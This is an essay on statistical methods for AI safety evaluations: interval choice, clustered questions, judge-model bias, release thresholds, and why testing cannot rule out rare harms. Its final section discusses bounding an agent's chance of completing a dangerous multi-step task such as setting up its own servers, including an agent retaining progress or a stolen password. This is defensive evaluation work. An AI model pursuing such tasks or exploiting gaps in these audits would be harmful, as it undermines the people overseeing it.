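$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{\text{passages}}\;\sum_{\text{pairs}} r_a r_b}$$

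N is the number of questions, and r is an answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the overall accuracy. The sums cover every pair of answers, a and b, about the same passage. Each product is positive if both answers are right or both are wrong. If the answers are unrelated, the positive and negative products roughly cancel.

Bowyer and colleagues simulate tests in which the model's accuracy on each passage is drawn from a beta distribution around its overall accuracy. A parameter d controls how similar the model's accuracy is across passages, and the correlation between two answers on the same passage is 1/(d + 1). At d = 1, the average value in the simulations, the correlation is 0.5. With 20 passages of five questions each, the variance of the score is then three times what it would be for independent questions, so the 100 questions give about as precise a score as 33 independent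 ones.

An exact binomial interval loses its guarantee here because the proof assumes independent tests. Suppose the true failure rate is 5%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 100 tests excludes 5% only if there are no failures or at least 11. With independent questions, these outcomes have probabilities of 0.6% and 1.1%, so coverage is 98.3%. With the clustered questions, the probabilities rise to 9.8% and 8.8%, and coverage drops to 81%. The upper limit then falls below the true failure rate almost four times as often as the guarantee allows, and this happens only when there are no failures.

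If every answer is right, every product in the formula for the clustered standard error is zero, so the interval again has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that the interval's coverage was too low on small tests, and they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian alternative. A crude one is to count passages instead of questions and fail a passage if any answer about it is wrong. After 20 clean passages, the exact upper limit on the share of failing passages is 16.8%. If every passage has the same number of questions, the failure rate for questions can't be higher than that share, so the limit applies to it too. This restores the guarantee if the passages are independent, but the limit is more than four times the 3.6% obtained by treating the questions as independent.

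The Bayesian solution is a hierarchical model that estimates the overall accuracy and the variation between passages together. Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 pairs of values for the overall accuracy and d from their priors. They weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of right answers on each passage, resample the pairs according to those weights, and take the middle 95% of the resulting accuracies. This was the only method they tested on clustered questions that had coverage close to the nominal level at every sample size. It also did well when the true accuracies came from distributions other than its prior.

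This is good evidence of calibration but not a guarantee, because the simulations drew d from the distribution the model assumed, even in the runs with a fixed accuracy. A real benchmark whose passages vary in some other way could give worse results. The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* offers similar hierarchical models for more complex tests, including tests of AI agents.

### Erring slightly on the conservative side

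Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents evalstats, a free software package that chooses an interval automatically for small AI tests. One of its stated principles is to "err slightly conservative," meaning that coverage should be at or a little above the nominal level. To choose the defaults, Arawjo simulated tests of 10 to 100 items at 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 repetitions of each combination. The results for pass-or-fail scores were:

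| 95% interval | Mean coverage | Lowest coverage | Mean width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

The bootstrap's lowest coverage is so poor because a system that fails 2% of the time passes ten out of ten tests 82% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a single point. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. With pass-or-fail scores, the bootstrap does no better than Wald, although many researchers consider it robust because it doesn't assume a normal distribution.

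The 81.0% for the uniform prior has a less harmful cause. With ten tests and a true failure rate of 2%, the interval for a single failure starts at 2.3%, so it just misses the true rate, erring on the high side.

The simulation overstates the Wilson interval's minimum coverage, at 90.8%, because it includes no failure rates below 2%. At those lower rates, Wilson's coverage falls as low as about 84%, while Clopper-Pearson's stays at or above 95%.

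The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is about 10% wider than Wilson's on average, but it does almost as well on the interval score, which combines width with accuracy. The score is the interval's width plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which a 95% interval misses the true value, so lower is better. It averages 0.239 for Jeffreys, 0.244 for Wilson and 0.248 for the exact interval, whose penalty is half of Wilson's and nearly makes up for its extra width. On samples from real benchmark results, the exact interval scores 3% worse than Wilson's. Arawjo chose Wilson as the default over Jeffreys because Jeffreys is Bayesian and the package otherwise presents its results in non-Bayesian terms. But by these figures, a safety team would lose very little by using the exact interval.

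Guaranteed methods lose more precision when used to compare models. One exact method gives an interval for the odds ratio, which is one model's odds of success divided by the other's. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, 43.5% of these intervals were infinitely wide with three questions, 6.5% with 30, and 1.9% with 100.

For two models tested on the same items, Arawjo considered a version of the May-Johnson interval the best overall, but in one setting its coverage was only 80%. Arawjo judged this unacceptable and chose the Bonett-Price interval, which is about 22% wider but whose coverage never fell below 90%.

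In an example with real data, Arawjo wrote eight prompts for a small model that sorts customer support tickets, ran them on 120 tickets, and repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets as if they were the whole test. Even after the bootstrap intervals were widened to allow for the 28 comparisons between pairs of prompts, at least one interval missed the true difference in about 90% of the draws. With Bonett-Price intervals, this happened in 0.6% of the draws, well below the 5% target. However, these intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of the draws, compared with 97% when each draw had 80 tickets. The default Bonett-Price intervals are therefore very conservative for comparisons on very small tests, and the way to fix this is to use more items.

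### When another model grades the answers

All these intervals assume that the grades are correct. Essays, advice and other open-ended answers have no simple answer key, so testers often use another language model as a judge. The judge makes errors, and grading more answers doesn't remove them.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If the true failure rate is p, this judge will report 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) on average, so a true rate of 5% appears as 13%. With 1,000 graded answers, the Wilson and exact intervals would both run from about 11% to 15%, well above the true rate. Their lengths would differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the choice between them hardly matters.

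This judge overstates any failure rate below 25%, which would cause false holds. A judge that accepted 30% of wrong answers but never rejected a right one would make the more dangerous error of understating the failure rate, so a true rate of 5% would be measured as 3.5%.

Arawjo found that high agreement with human graders, which researchers often cite to defend an AI judge, is poor protection against false positives, where a test finds a difference that doesn't exist. In simulations of ratings from 1 to 5 with a biased judge, standard tests produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a range researchers commonly call "almost perfect." The false-positive rate returned to its nominal 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. One reason is that a judge with little random error can still slightly favor one group, for example by preferring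 longer answers, and the low noise makes even a small bias look statistically significant. For pass-or-fail grades, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but in one case with agreement of 0.81, false positives still occurred about 37% of the time.

Arawjo also gives an example with 860 real essays that students learning English wrote on four topics. Six AI judges from different providers scored every essay, and their average score agreed reasonably well with trained human raters (0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic). A standard test on the AI scores found a highly significant difference between the topics (p = 0.0002), but the human raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

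The correction Arawjo recommends is prediction-powered inference. People grade a random sample of the answers, and the method uses these grades to estimate the judge's average error. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

where f is the judge's score, y is the human score, N is the number of answers the judge graded, and n is the number that people also graded. The interval has to allow for uncertainty in both terms. If the judge is poor, the second term varies widely and the interval is wide. Simply subtracting the estimated bias and then treating all N scores as human grades would make the interval much too narrow.

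For the essays, the corrected test gave p = 0.31. Arawjo repeated the test 300 times, each time randomly choosing which 30 essays per topic had human scores, and it found a difference in 5.0% of the runs. Adding the judges' scores made the 30 human ratings per topic about as informative as 47 human ratings alone. But the method depends on choosing the human-graded sample at random and on the human grades being good. It also relies on approximations that can fail with very few human grades, so evalstats requires at least 15. It is a calibrated method supported by simulations, with no guarantee for small samples.

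### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance recommends error bars but does not prescribe a method for calculating them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The trade publication Executive Gov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against overgeneralizing benchmark results. The international guidance of July 2026 still cites the draft.

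To specify what an error bar should describe, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a February 2026 report, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 90 of 100 questions right. Its accuracy on this benchmark is exactly 90%, with no uncertainty, but its accuracy on similar questions is still uncertain, with a Wilson interval from 82.6% to 94.5%. Release decisions depend on accuracy on the wider population, because users will ask new questions.

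NIST considers the ordinary standard error of the average score valid for that purpose. It also recommends considering mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, the mixed models gave narrower intervals. They also need more assumptions, some of which testers can check against the data.

NAAIMES advises testers to check AI judges against human grades on a representative sample, and mentions prediction-powered inference as one way to improve reliability. For risk assessment, it suggests reporting worst-case statistics instead of average accuracy. It asks for "appropriate uncertainty quantification" and lists standard errors, confidence intervals and Bayesian credible intervals as examples, but does not warn that the usual standard error is zero after a perfect score.

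## Deciding on release from a few hundred tests

Official guidance does not specify which method to use, so two teams can follow it, see identical results and make opposite decisions. Suppose a developer may release a language model only if a 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is below 1%. This bound is one-sided, meaning it sets no lower limit, because the release decision depends only on how high the rate could be. It allows a 5% chance of understating the rate and equals the upper limit of a two-sided 90% interval with 5% on each side.

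### The rule of three

Testers send the model n independent requests typical of its use and see no harmful answers. A model with a harmful-answer rate p produces such a clean record with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact upper bound is the rate at which that probability equals 5%:

$$(1-p_U)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After 280 clean tests the bound is 1.06%, so the developer has to hold the model back. The bound reaches 1% at ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1 clean tests, so release requires at least 299.

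For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n times the bound is close to −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Rounding this to 3 gives the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n clean tests. Both approximations slightly raise the result, so the rule never understates the exact bound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They gave it for samples of more than 30 patients. At 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%.

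After n clean tests, the rule of three limits the expected number of failures in the next n uses to three, but the actual number can be higher. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) points out that it is a mistake to treat three as the most failures that will occur, as people sometimes do. If all failure rates were equally likely beforehand and n is large, the chance of at most k failures in the next n uses is 1 − (½)^(k+1). This is 93.75% for at most three failures and 96.9% for at most four, so the paper suggests a "Rule of Four" for counts.

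### Opposite decisions from the same data

With no failures, Wilson's one-sided bound reduces to z²/(n + z²), where z is now 1.645 and z² is 2.706. The Jeffreys bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters ½ and n + ½, or roughly 1.92/n. The last three columns of the table describe a team that runs the fewest tests its method allows and releases the model if none fails.

| Method | Bound after 280 clean tests | Decision | Fewest clean tests for release | Chance of releasing a model with a 1% rate | Chance of holding back a model with a 0.1% rate |
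|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.06% | Hold | 299 | 5.0% | 25.9% |
| Wilson | 0.96% | Release | 268 | 6.8% | 23.5% |
| Jeffreys | 0.68% | Release | 191 | 14.7% | 17.4% |

All three methods are nominally 95%, but the Jeffreys rule passes a model right at the limit about one time in seven. An exact bound would do the same at a confidence level of about 85%. This holds for any reasonably long record with no failures, because both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n and 1.92 is −ln 0.147. By the same calculation, Wilson's 95% bound matches an exact bound at about 93%. A team that prefers Jeffreys here therefore accepts a 15% chance of false release at the limit, compared with 5% under the exact 95% bound. That may be reasonable, but the team could make the choice explicit by using an 85% exact bound.

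A Bayesian could instead read the 95% as the probability that this model's failure rate is below the bound, given the prior. But when no test has failed, the result depends heavily on the prior. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) calculated upper bounds for 167 patients without a bad reaction, with the symmetric priors that statisticians use to express ignorance. The bound ranged from 1.8%, with a uniform prior, to arbitrarily close to zero. They also found these priors unrealistic, since each puts half its probability on failure rates above 50%. Tuyl and colleagues found that only two of the common priors agree with the rule of three. One is the uniform prior, with which the developer would need 298 clean tests, one fewer than with the exact method.

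The ranking of Wilson and exact reverses if the release rule uses the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval. After 280 clean tests, Wilson's upper limit is 1.35% and the exact one is 1.31%. The smallest clean record that passes is 381 tests with Wilson and 368 with exact. Wilson's limit is higher for every clean record of 46 tests or more, so a reviewer who expects the exact interval to be the more cautious one would be wrong here. With no failures, Wilson's limit is close to z²/n and the exact limit is close to −ln α/n, where α is the chance of error allowed on that side. At α = 5% these are 2.71/n and 3.00/n, but at α = 2.5% they are 3.84/n and 3.69/n.

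Most of the evidence for approximate methods comes from two-sided intervals, where errors at the two ends can cancel, so it doesn't transfer well to one-sided bounds. Brown and colleagues, who recommended the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals for small samples, warned that the skew of the binomial distribution can distort one-sided intervals more than the fact that failures come in whole numbers. Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, compared ten one-sided methods on samples of 30 and found that the coverage of the Jeffreys method dropped sharply when the true proportion was near 0% or 100%.

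Liu and Kott preferred two formulas designed for one-sided use, including one of their own. Their own formula gives an upper bound of 0.76% after 280 clean tests and would permit release after 214. A model with a 1% failure rate has an 11.6% chance of passing all 214, so even a formula designed for one-sided use more than doubles the nominal error on a clean record. Thulin calculated that the exact upper bound is, on average, about 1/(2n) further from the true rate than Jeffreys and two other approximate bounds, where n is the number of tests. With 280 tests, that difference is 0.18 percentage points. If all 280 are clean, the exact and Jeffreys bounds differ by 0.38 points, about twice the average, so the choice of method matters most when no test fails.

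### Choosing the number of tests

At many sample sizes, all three methods lead to the same decision. With 299 to 389 tests, for example, each allows release only if the model gives no harmful answers, so a team planning 300 tests doesn't need to debate which to use. Jeffreys begins to allow one harmful answer at 390 tests, Wilson at 446 and the exact method at 473. A team that plans 280 tests and uses the exact method will waste its money, because even a result with no harmful answers would not allow release.

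Running more tests also reduces false holds better than using a looser method. If the team plans 473 tests and allows one harmful answer, it holds back a model with a 0.1% rate only 8.2% of the time, compared with 25.9% if it requires 299 clean tests. A model with a 1% rate still passes just 5.0% of the time. Both error rates are lower than for Jeffreys with 191 tests, though the team needs about two and a half times as many tests.

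However, it has to choose the number of tests in advance. Suppose it runs 299 tests and releases the model if there are no harmful answers. If there is exactly one, it runs another 174 tests and releases the model if those produce none. Each stage would have satisfied the exact method by itself, but a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time now has a 7.6% chance of being released.

Trying several versions of a system on the same tests has a similar effect, and there is a standard correction. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) applies it when using one-sided exact bounds to decide when a compressed medical model may replace the full-precision version. The procedure fixes a list of G confidence thresholds before anyone looks at the certification data and allows each an error probability of δ/G instead of δ, so the chance that any of the bounds is too low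 is at most δ. In the release example, splitting the 5% among ten candidate versions would raise the number of clean tests each needs from 299 to 528.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the same exact bound to the share of attacks that an AI filter misses. It keeps the examples used for certification separate from those used to generate the filter's prompts. The proof also requires the certification attacks to be a random sample of the attacks the filter will face, which is hard to guarantee when attackers can change their methods.

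Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small language model, responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections. The exact upper bound on its rate of unsafe responses is 0.99%, so the model would pass under the 1% rule, with only one more request than the minimum needed. A single unsafe response would have raised the bound to 1.6% by the exact method and 1.3% by Jeffreys, and the model would have failed under either.

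The 0.99% depends on the 300 requests being independent. Kaur notes that developers usually write test prompts in families from a limited number of templates. If the 300 consisted of 30 families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, a model with a 1% failure rate would show no failures about 12% of the time instead of 5%. This adds nearly as much risk as switching from exact to Jeffreys, and no formula that assumes independent tests would remove it. The bound also covers only single requests. In longer conversations, where a simulated user kept pushing, the same model responded appropriately throughout in 99% of cases through Anthropic's developer interface and 98% on its website.

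### The worst case and the cost ratio

Nothing so far justifies the 5%. To derive an acceptable error rate, someone has to say how bad each mistake is. Let a false release be L times as bad as a false hold.

A minimax rule is one that makes the largest expected loss, over all possible true rates, as small as possible. Let a be the chance that a rule releases a model exactly at the 1% limit. For a model just above the limit, the expected loss is L × a, counted in false holds. For a model just below it, the expected loss is 1 − a. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

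$$a=\frac{1}{1+L}$$

An accepted error of 5% therefore suits someone who thinks a false release is 19 times as bad as a false hold. If they think it is 100 times as bad, the accepted error falls to about 1% and the smallest clean record rises to 460 tests.

Taken literally, though, this criterion is useless. The worst case is always a model very close to the limit, and no number of tests can establish which side it is on. A regulator who ignored the tests and released one model in 20 at random would have the same worst-case loss as one who demanded 299 clean tests. Mistakes this close to the limit also hardly matter, since a model with a rate of 1.001% does about as much harm as one with 0.999%.

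The criterion is sensible if it ignores models near the limit and counts only clear mistakes, such as releasing a model with a 1% rate or holding back one with a 0.1% rate. With L = 10, the worst-case losses for the three clean-record rules in the table, measured in false holds, are 0.5 for exact, 0.7 for Wilson and 1.5 for Jeffreys. Jeffreys has the lowest worst-case loss only if L is below 1.6, and few people would put the harm of an unsafe release that low.

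### Expected loss

The alternative is to weigh each mistake by its probability. Releasing a model costs L if it is bad, and holding it costs 1 if it is good, so release has the lower expected loss when

$$L\times P(\text{bad}\mid\text{data}) < P(\text{good}\mid\text{data})$$

Dividing by P(good | data) shows that the odds that the model is bad must be below 1/L. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the prior odds O, from before the tests, multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ, which is the probability of the data if the model is bad divided by their probability if it is good. The developer should therefore release when

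$$\Lambda<\frac{1}{L\,O}$$

Kaur derives this threshold for AI safety tests. If bad models have a 1% rate and good ones 0.1%, then Λ after n clean tests is (0.99/0.999)ⁿ, so each clean test lowers the odds by 0.9%. The smallest clean record that justifies release depends on both the cost ratio and the prior:

| Cost of a false release, in false holds | 10% of models bad | 50% bad | 90% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
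| 10 | 12 tests | 255 tests | 498 tests |
| 100 | 267 tests | 509 tests | 752 tests |
| 1,000 | 521 tests | 764 tests | 1,007 tests |

Raising the cost ratio tenfold always adds about 254 tests. The required number also depends on the failure rate assumed for a good model. Kaur compares a 1% rate with a 0.5% rate, which are harder to tell apart than the rates behind the table, and so needs 915 clean tests instead of 509.

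An expected-loss rule can be stricter than a guarantee, as it was for the company where only one system in ten was good, but it can also be more lenient. With L = 10 again, the rule allows release only if the chance that the model is bad is below one in 11, or about 9%. If only 10% of models are bad and this model gave one harmful answer in 300 tests, the chance that it is bad is 7%. The expected-loss rule therefore allows its release, while the exact rule does not.

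Whether the extra leniency of Jeffreys is worthwhile depends on how many models are bad and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose that of 1,000 models, 900 are good, with a 0.1% failure rate, and 100 are bad, with a 1% failure rate. Requiring 299 clean tests releases 5 bad models and holds back 233 good ones. Requiring 191, as Jeffreys does, releases 15 bad models and holds back 157 good ones. Switching to Jeffreys therefore releases 76 more good models and 10 more bad ones, which is a gain if a false release does less than about eight times as much harm as a false hold. If half of the 1,000 models are bad, the switch releases 42 more good models and 49 more bad ones, which is a loss even if both mistakes are equally harmful.

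People rarely agree on how much worse one error is than the other, but they can show how much the decision depends on that ratio. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studies whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the standard order or to send it outside that order. If wrongly sending a kidney outside the order is β times as bad as wrongly keeping it in, the best rule is to keep it in when the probability that it belongs there is at least 1/(1 + β). The study reports results for seven values of β, chosen in advance, from 0.1 to 9, over which the threshold falls from 91% to 10%. A developer could likewise report the ratio at which a release decision changes. If half of all models are bad, that ratio is 12.6 after 280 clean tests.

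All these rules treat every bad model as equally bad. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026), which concerns launching or rolling back changes after an experiment, instead averages the loss over all plausible sizes of the effect. In its simplest version, the loss is proportional to the effect. If harm is likewise proportional to the failure rate, and harm and benefit balance at a rate of 1%, the decision depends only on the average plausible rate. With a uniform prior, that average is 1/(n + 2) after n clean tests, so it drops below 1% after 99. Continuing to 299 clean tests further reduces the chance that the true rate is above 1%, but someone who cares only about average harm would not need the extra tests.

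### Delay, and who supplies the prior

The best argument for expected loss is that holding a system back can also do harm. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent, which patients receive before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, 12 times the old agent's, and it would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to bring the bound below 0.15%. If the new agent is safer, everyone who receives the old one in the meantime bears an unnecessary risk. A developer who delays replacing a flawed model with a better one likewise exposes people to unnecessary risk.

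*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this trade-off for a lab that commits to a waiting period before releasing a more capable system. The best waiting period gets shorter as the losses from delay grow and longer as the jump in capability grows, whereas a 5% limit on false releases stays the same in both cases.

Winkler and colleagues also object to using cautious estimates as inputs to later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. Using an average based on both the data and medical experts' advice gave 5.3%. The upper bound made the disorder look less likely because it overstated the false-positive rate. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be "candid"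 instead of conservative and report the whole range of plausible rates with their probabilities.

But candor requires a prior, and the contrast agent example shows how much the estimate can depend on which prior is chosen. Winkler and colleagues assume that the new agent's risk is on average the same as the old one's and has a 95% chance of being below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their average estimate falls to 0.022%, a seventh of the old risk. A different prior with the same starting average, but less weight on rates very close to zero, gives an estimate of 0.12%. Under any prior that starts at the old agent's risk, a single patient without a reaction makes the new agent look safer, so the only protection against this is to start with a more pessimistic prior.

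A developer with a product to sell has little reason to be pessimistic about its own models. With a cost ratio of 100, a regulator who thinks half of all models are bad needs 509 clean tests, while a developer who says that only 1% of its models are bad needs two. The exact bound is 1.06% after 280 clean tests whatever anyone believes, so it suits a regulator who must treat competing companies alike and can't check their private estimates. An interested party can still influence the release decision through the 1% limit, the confidence level, the definition of a harmful answer or the choice of the Jeffreys bound over the exact one. But a regulator can fix all of these in public before testing starts, which is much harder to do for a belief about one company's models.

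Some of the conflict disappears if developers publish the evidence separately from the prior. Kaur's reporting template for tests without a failure includes the exact bound, the likelihood ratio, the cost ratio and the prior odds. A model with a 0.1% failure rate is 12.6 times as likely to pass 280 tests without a failure as one with a 1% rate. The optimistic developer can combine this ratio with its own prior and get a 0.08% chance that the model is bad, while the regulator, starting from even odds, gets 7.4%. At a cost ratio of 100, release requires a chance below 1%, so they still disagree. But they disagree only about how many of the developer's models are bad, and the developer's record on earlier releases is evidence about that.

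## Failures too rare to find by testing

A few hundred tests can show that a system fails less than 1% of the time, but they will almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in 100,000 requests. A model with that failure rate has a 99.7% chance of passing all of 299 tests. At 10 million requests a day, it would still cause the harm about 100 times.

### The argument from software reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that nobody could show that a complex program meets such a requirement before it has been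 used a great deal.

Their calculation assumes that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate. The observer's prior for that rate has two parameters, a and b, and b works like a number of failure-free hours that the observer has credited to the program in advance. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the probability that the program runs for another t hours without one is

$$R(t)=\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

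For an observer with no prior information, the probability that a program that has run for time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

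Testers can send a language model many requests in parallel, so they measure testing in requests instead of hours. But users also send requests in parallel. After 10,000 tests without a failure, there is about an even chance of a failure in the next 10,000 requests. A service with 10 million requests a day receives 10,000 in under 90 seconds.

A strong prior changes the answer, but then the answer comes almost entirely from the prior. With a = 1, the program has an even chance of running for another b + t₀ hours without failing. If testers have time for 1,000 hours and want that figure to be a million, b must be 999,000. This means they must have believed before the test that the program had an even chance of running for 999,000 hours without failing.

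A developer's record on earlier products could support such a belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and observers began with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%. The remaining 8% chance of failure is far too large to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

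Finding and fixing faults also has limits. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones are harder to find and individually matter less. In data from some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. They suggested designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software being so extremely reliable. Under guidance for Britain's nuclear industry, for example, analysts could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

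### What a clean record is worth

Kaur applies a similar argument to AI safety tests, using the likelihood ratio. If a bad model has harm rate p and a good one has half that rate, the ratio after n clean tests is

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n\approx e^{-np/2}$$

After 520 clean tests, the number of prompts in one widely used harmful-prompt set, the ratio is 0.77 for p = 0.1% and 0.997 for p = 0.001%. In the second case, the clean record lowers the odds that the model is bad by only 0.3%.

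The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. The table shows how often a bad model would pass all 2,100, and how many tests without a failure would meet each of two standards. The last column is based on the assumptions that a false release is 100 times as bad as a false hold and that half of all models are bad, so the tests must lower the odds that a model is bad by a factor of 100.

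| Harm rate of a bad model | Chance of passing 2,100 tests | Clean tests to keep false release below 5% | Clean tests at a 100-to-1 cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.1% | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.2% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 81.1% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97.9% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

Kaur also calculates a boundary below which no feasible test is informative. If testers can run at most N tests, and a result counts as informative only when it at least halves the odds that the model is bad, the boundary is

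$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{\ln 2}{N/2}$$

For N = 100,000, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000 if the tests only have to halve the odds, which is a weak standard. If they have to lower the odds a hundredfold, the boundary rises to about 9 in 100,000.

These figures depend on several assumptions. Comparing a bad model with one that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often, roughly halves the required number of tests, to about 460,000 for a rate of one in 100,000. The assumption of even prior odds matters much more. A developer who believes only 1% of its models are bad would need only about 2,000 clean tests for the same rate, although 98% of bad models would pass that many. The calculation also requires independent tests. If they came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the required number would nearly double. The harm rate also depends on how graders define harm, and a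 stricter definition can raise it above the boundary.

The limit of 100,000 tests is an assumption about cost. Automated prompts are cheap, and a large developer could probably run a million of them. Writing a million independent prompts that resemble real requests would be much harder, as would grading the answers with fewer errors than there are real failures. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms for every real harm.

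Changing the statistical method doesn't solve the problem. After 2,100 clean tests, the exact 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.14%, or one in 701. That bound is correct, but it is more than 140 times a rate of one in 100,000. With a uniform prior, the average estimate is one in 2,102, and a more optimistic prior could give one in a million. Both averages are largely consistent with the data, so the estimate mostly reflects the prior.

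A skilled attack can provide much more evidence per attempt. In Kaur's illustrative example, an expert's campaign succeeds against 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is bad fall ninefold, and three independent failures lower them 729-fold. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of good models, one failure lowers the odds by only a third. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the previous answers. Testers would also have to measure how often the attack works on models known to be bad, and almost no laboratory reports that rate.

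### Dangerous tasks with several steps

Another way to study rare events is to divide them into more common ones. An AI agent may almost never complete a long dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers, so testers split the task into milestones. They prepare the situation at the start of each milestone and let the agent attempt only that part. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what a record of failures in such tests proves about an agent that can try many times.

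Phuong and colleagues (2024) tested two early Gemini models on a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten attempts at each milestone, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent loses all its progress at every failure, these results support, with 97.5% confidence, a limit of 1% on its chance of completing the task in up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support the same limit for only 10 attempts.

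To see where these numbers come from, suppose each milestone has the same success rate p. The probability of 40 failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which drops to 2.5% at p = 8.8%, so the calculation uses 8.8% as the highest plausible rate. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it can finish only with four successes in a row. A run of four can start at B − 3 places in B attempts, so

$$P(\text{finish})\le (B-3)\,p^4$$

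With p = 8.8%, this stays below 1% up to B = 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, its four successes don't have to be consecutive. The chance of getting four is then 0.8% in 10 attempts, 1.2% in 11, and almost 100% in 169.

The gap grows with longer campaigns. To show that an agent with a million attempts has at most a one in 10,000 chance of finishing a four-milestone task, testers need about 1,200 failed attempts if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none. Testers therefore have to know whether the agent can save files, keep a stolen password or continue from a half-finished program before they can interpret a test record with no successes.

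The guaranteed limit is sometimes less cautious than one calculated from priors. Phuong and colleagues used independent uniform priors for the four milestones and calculated a 97.5% limit of just under one in 2,700 for completing the task in a single run. The exact limit for the same run is 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600.

Both limits multiply the milestones' success rates, which isn't always justified. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that an agent succeeds at a milestone no more often in deployment than in the audit, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. They call this the transport assumption and note that the audit does not test it.

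A cap that holds only on average is not enough. Suppose an agent can do the whole task in 5% of campaigns, perhaps because someone left an administrator's password within its reach, and can't pass any milestone in the rest. If every audit attempt starts afresh, each succeeds 5% of the time, and all 40 fail 13% of the time. If failures erase all progress, the formula gives a completion risk of 0.1% for 169 attempts at this success rate, but the true risk is 5% because the milestones succeed or fail together. If nothing rules out such links, 40 failures at single milestones are only as informative as 40 failures at the whole task, so a completion rate of up to about 9% for each full run remains plausible.

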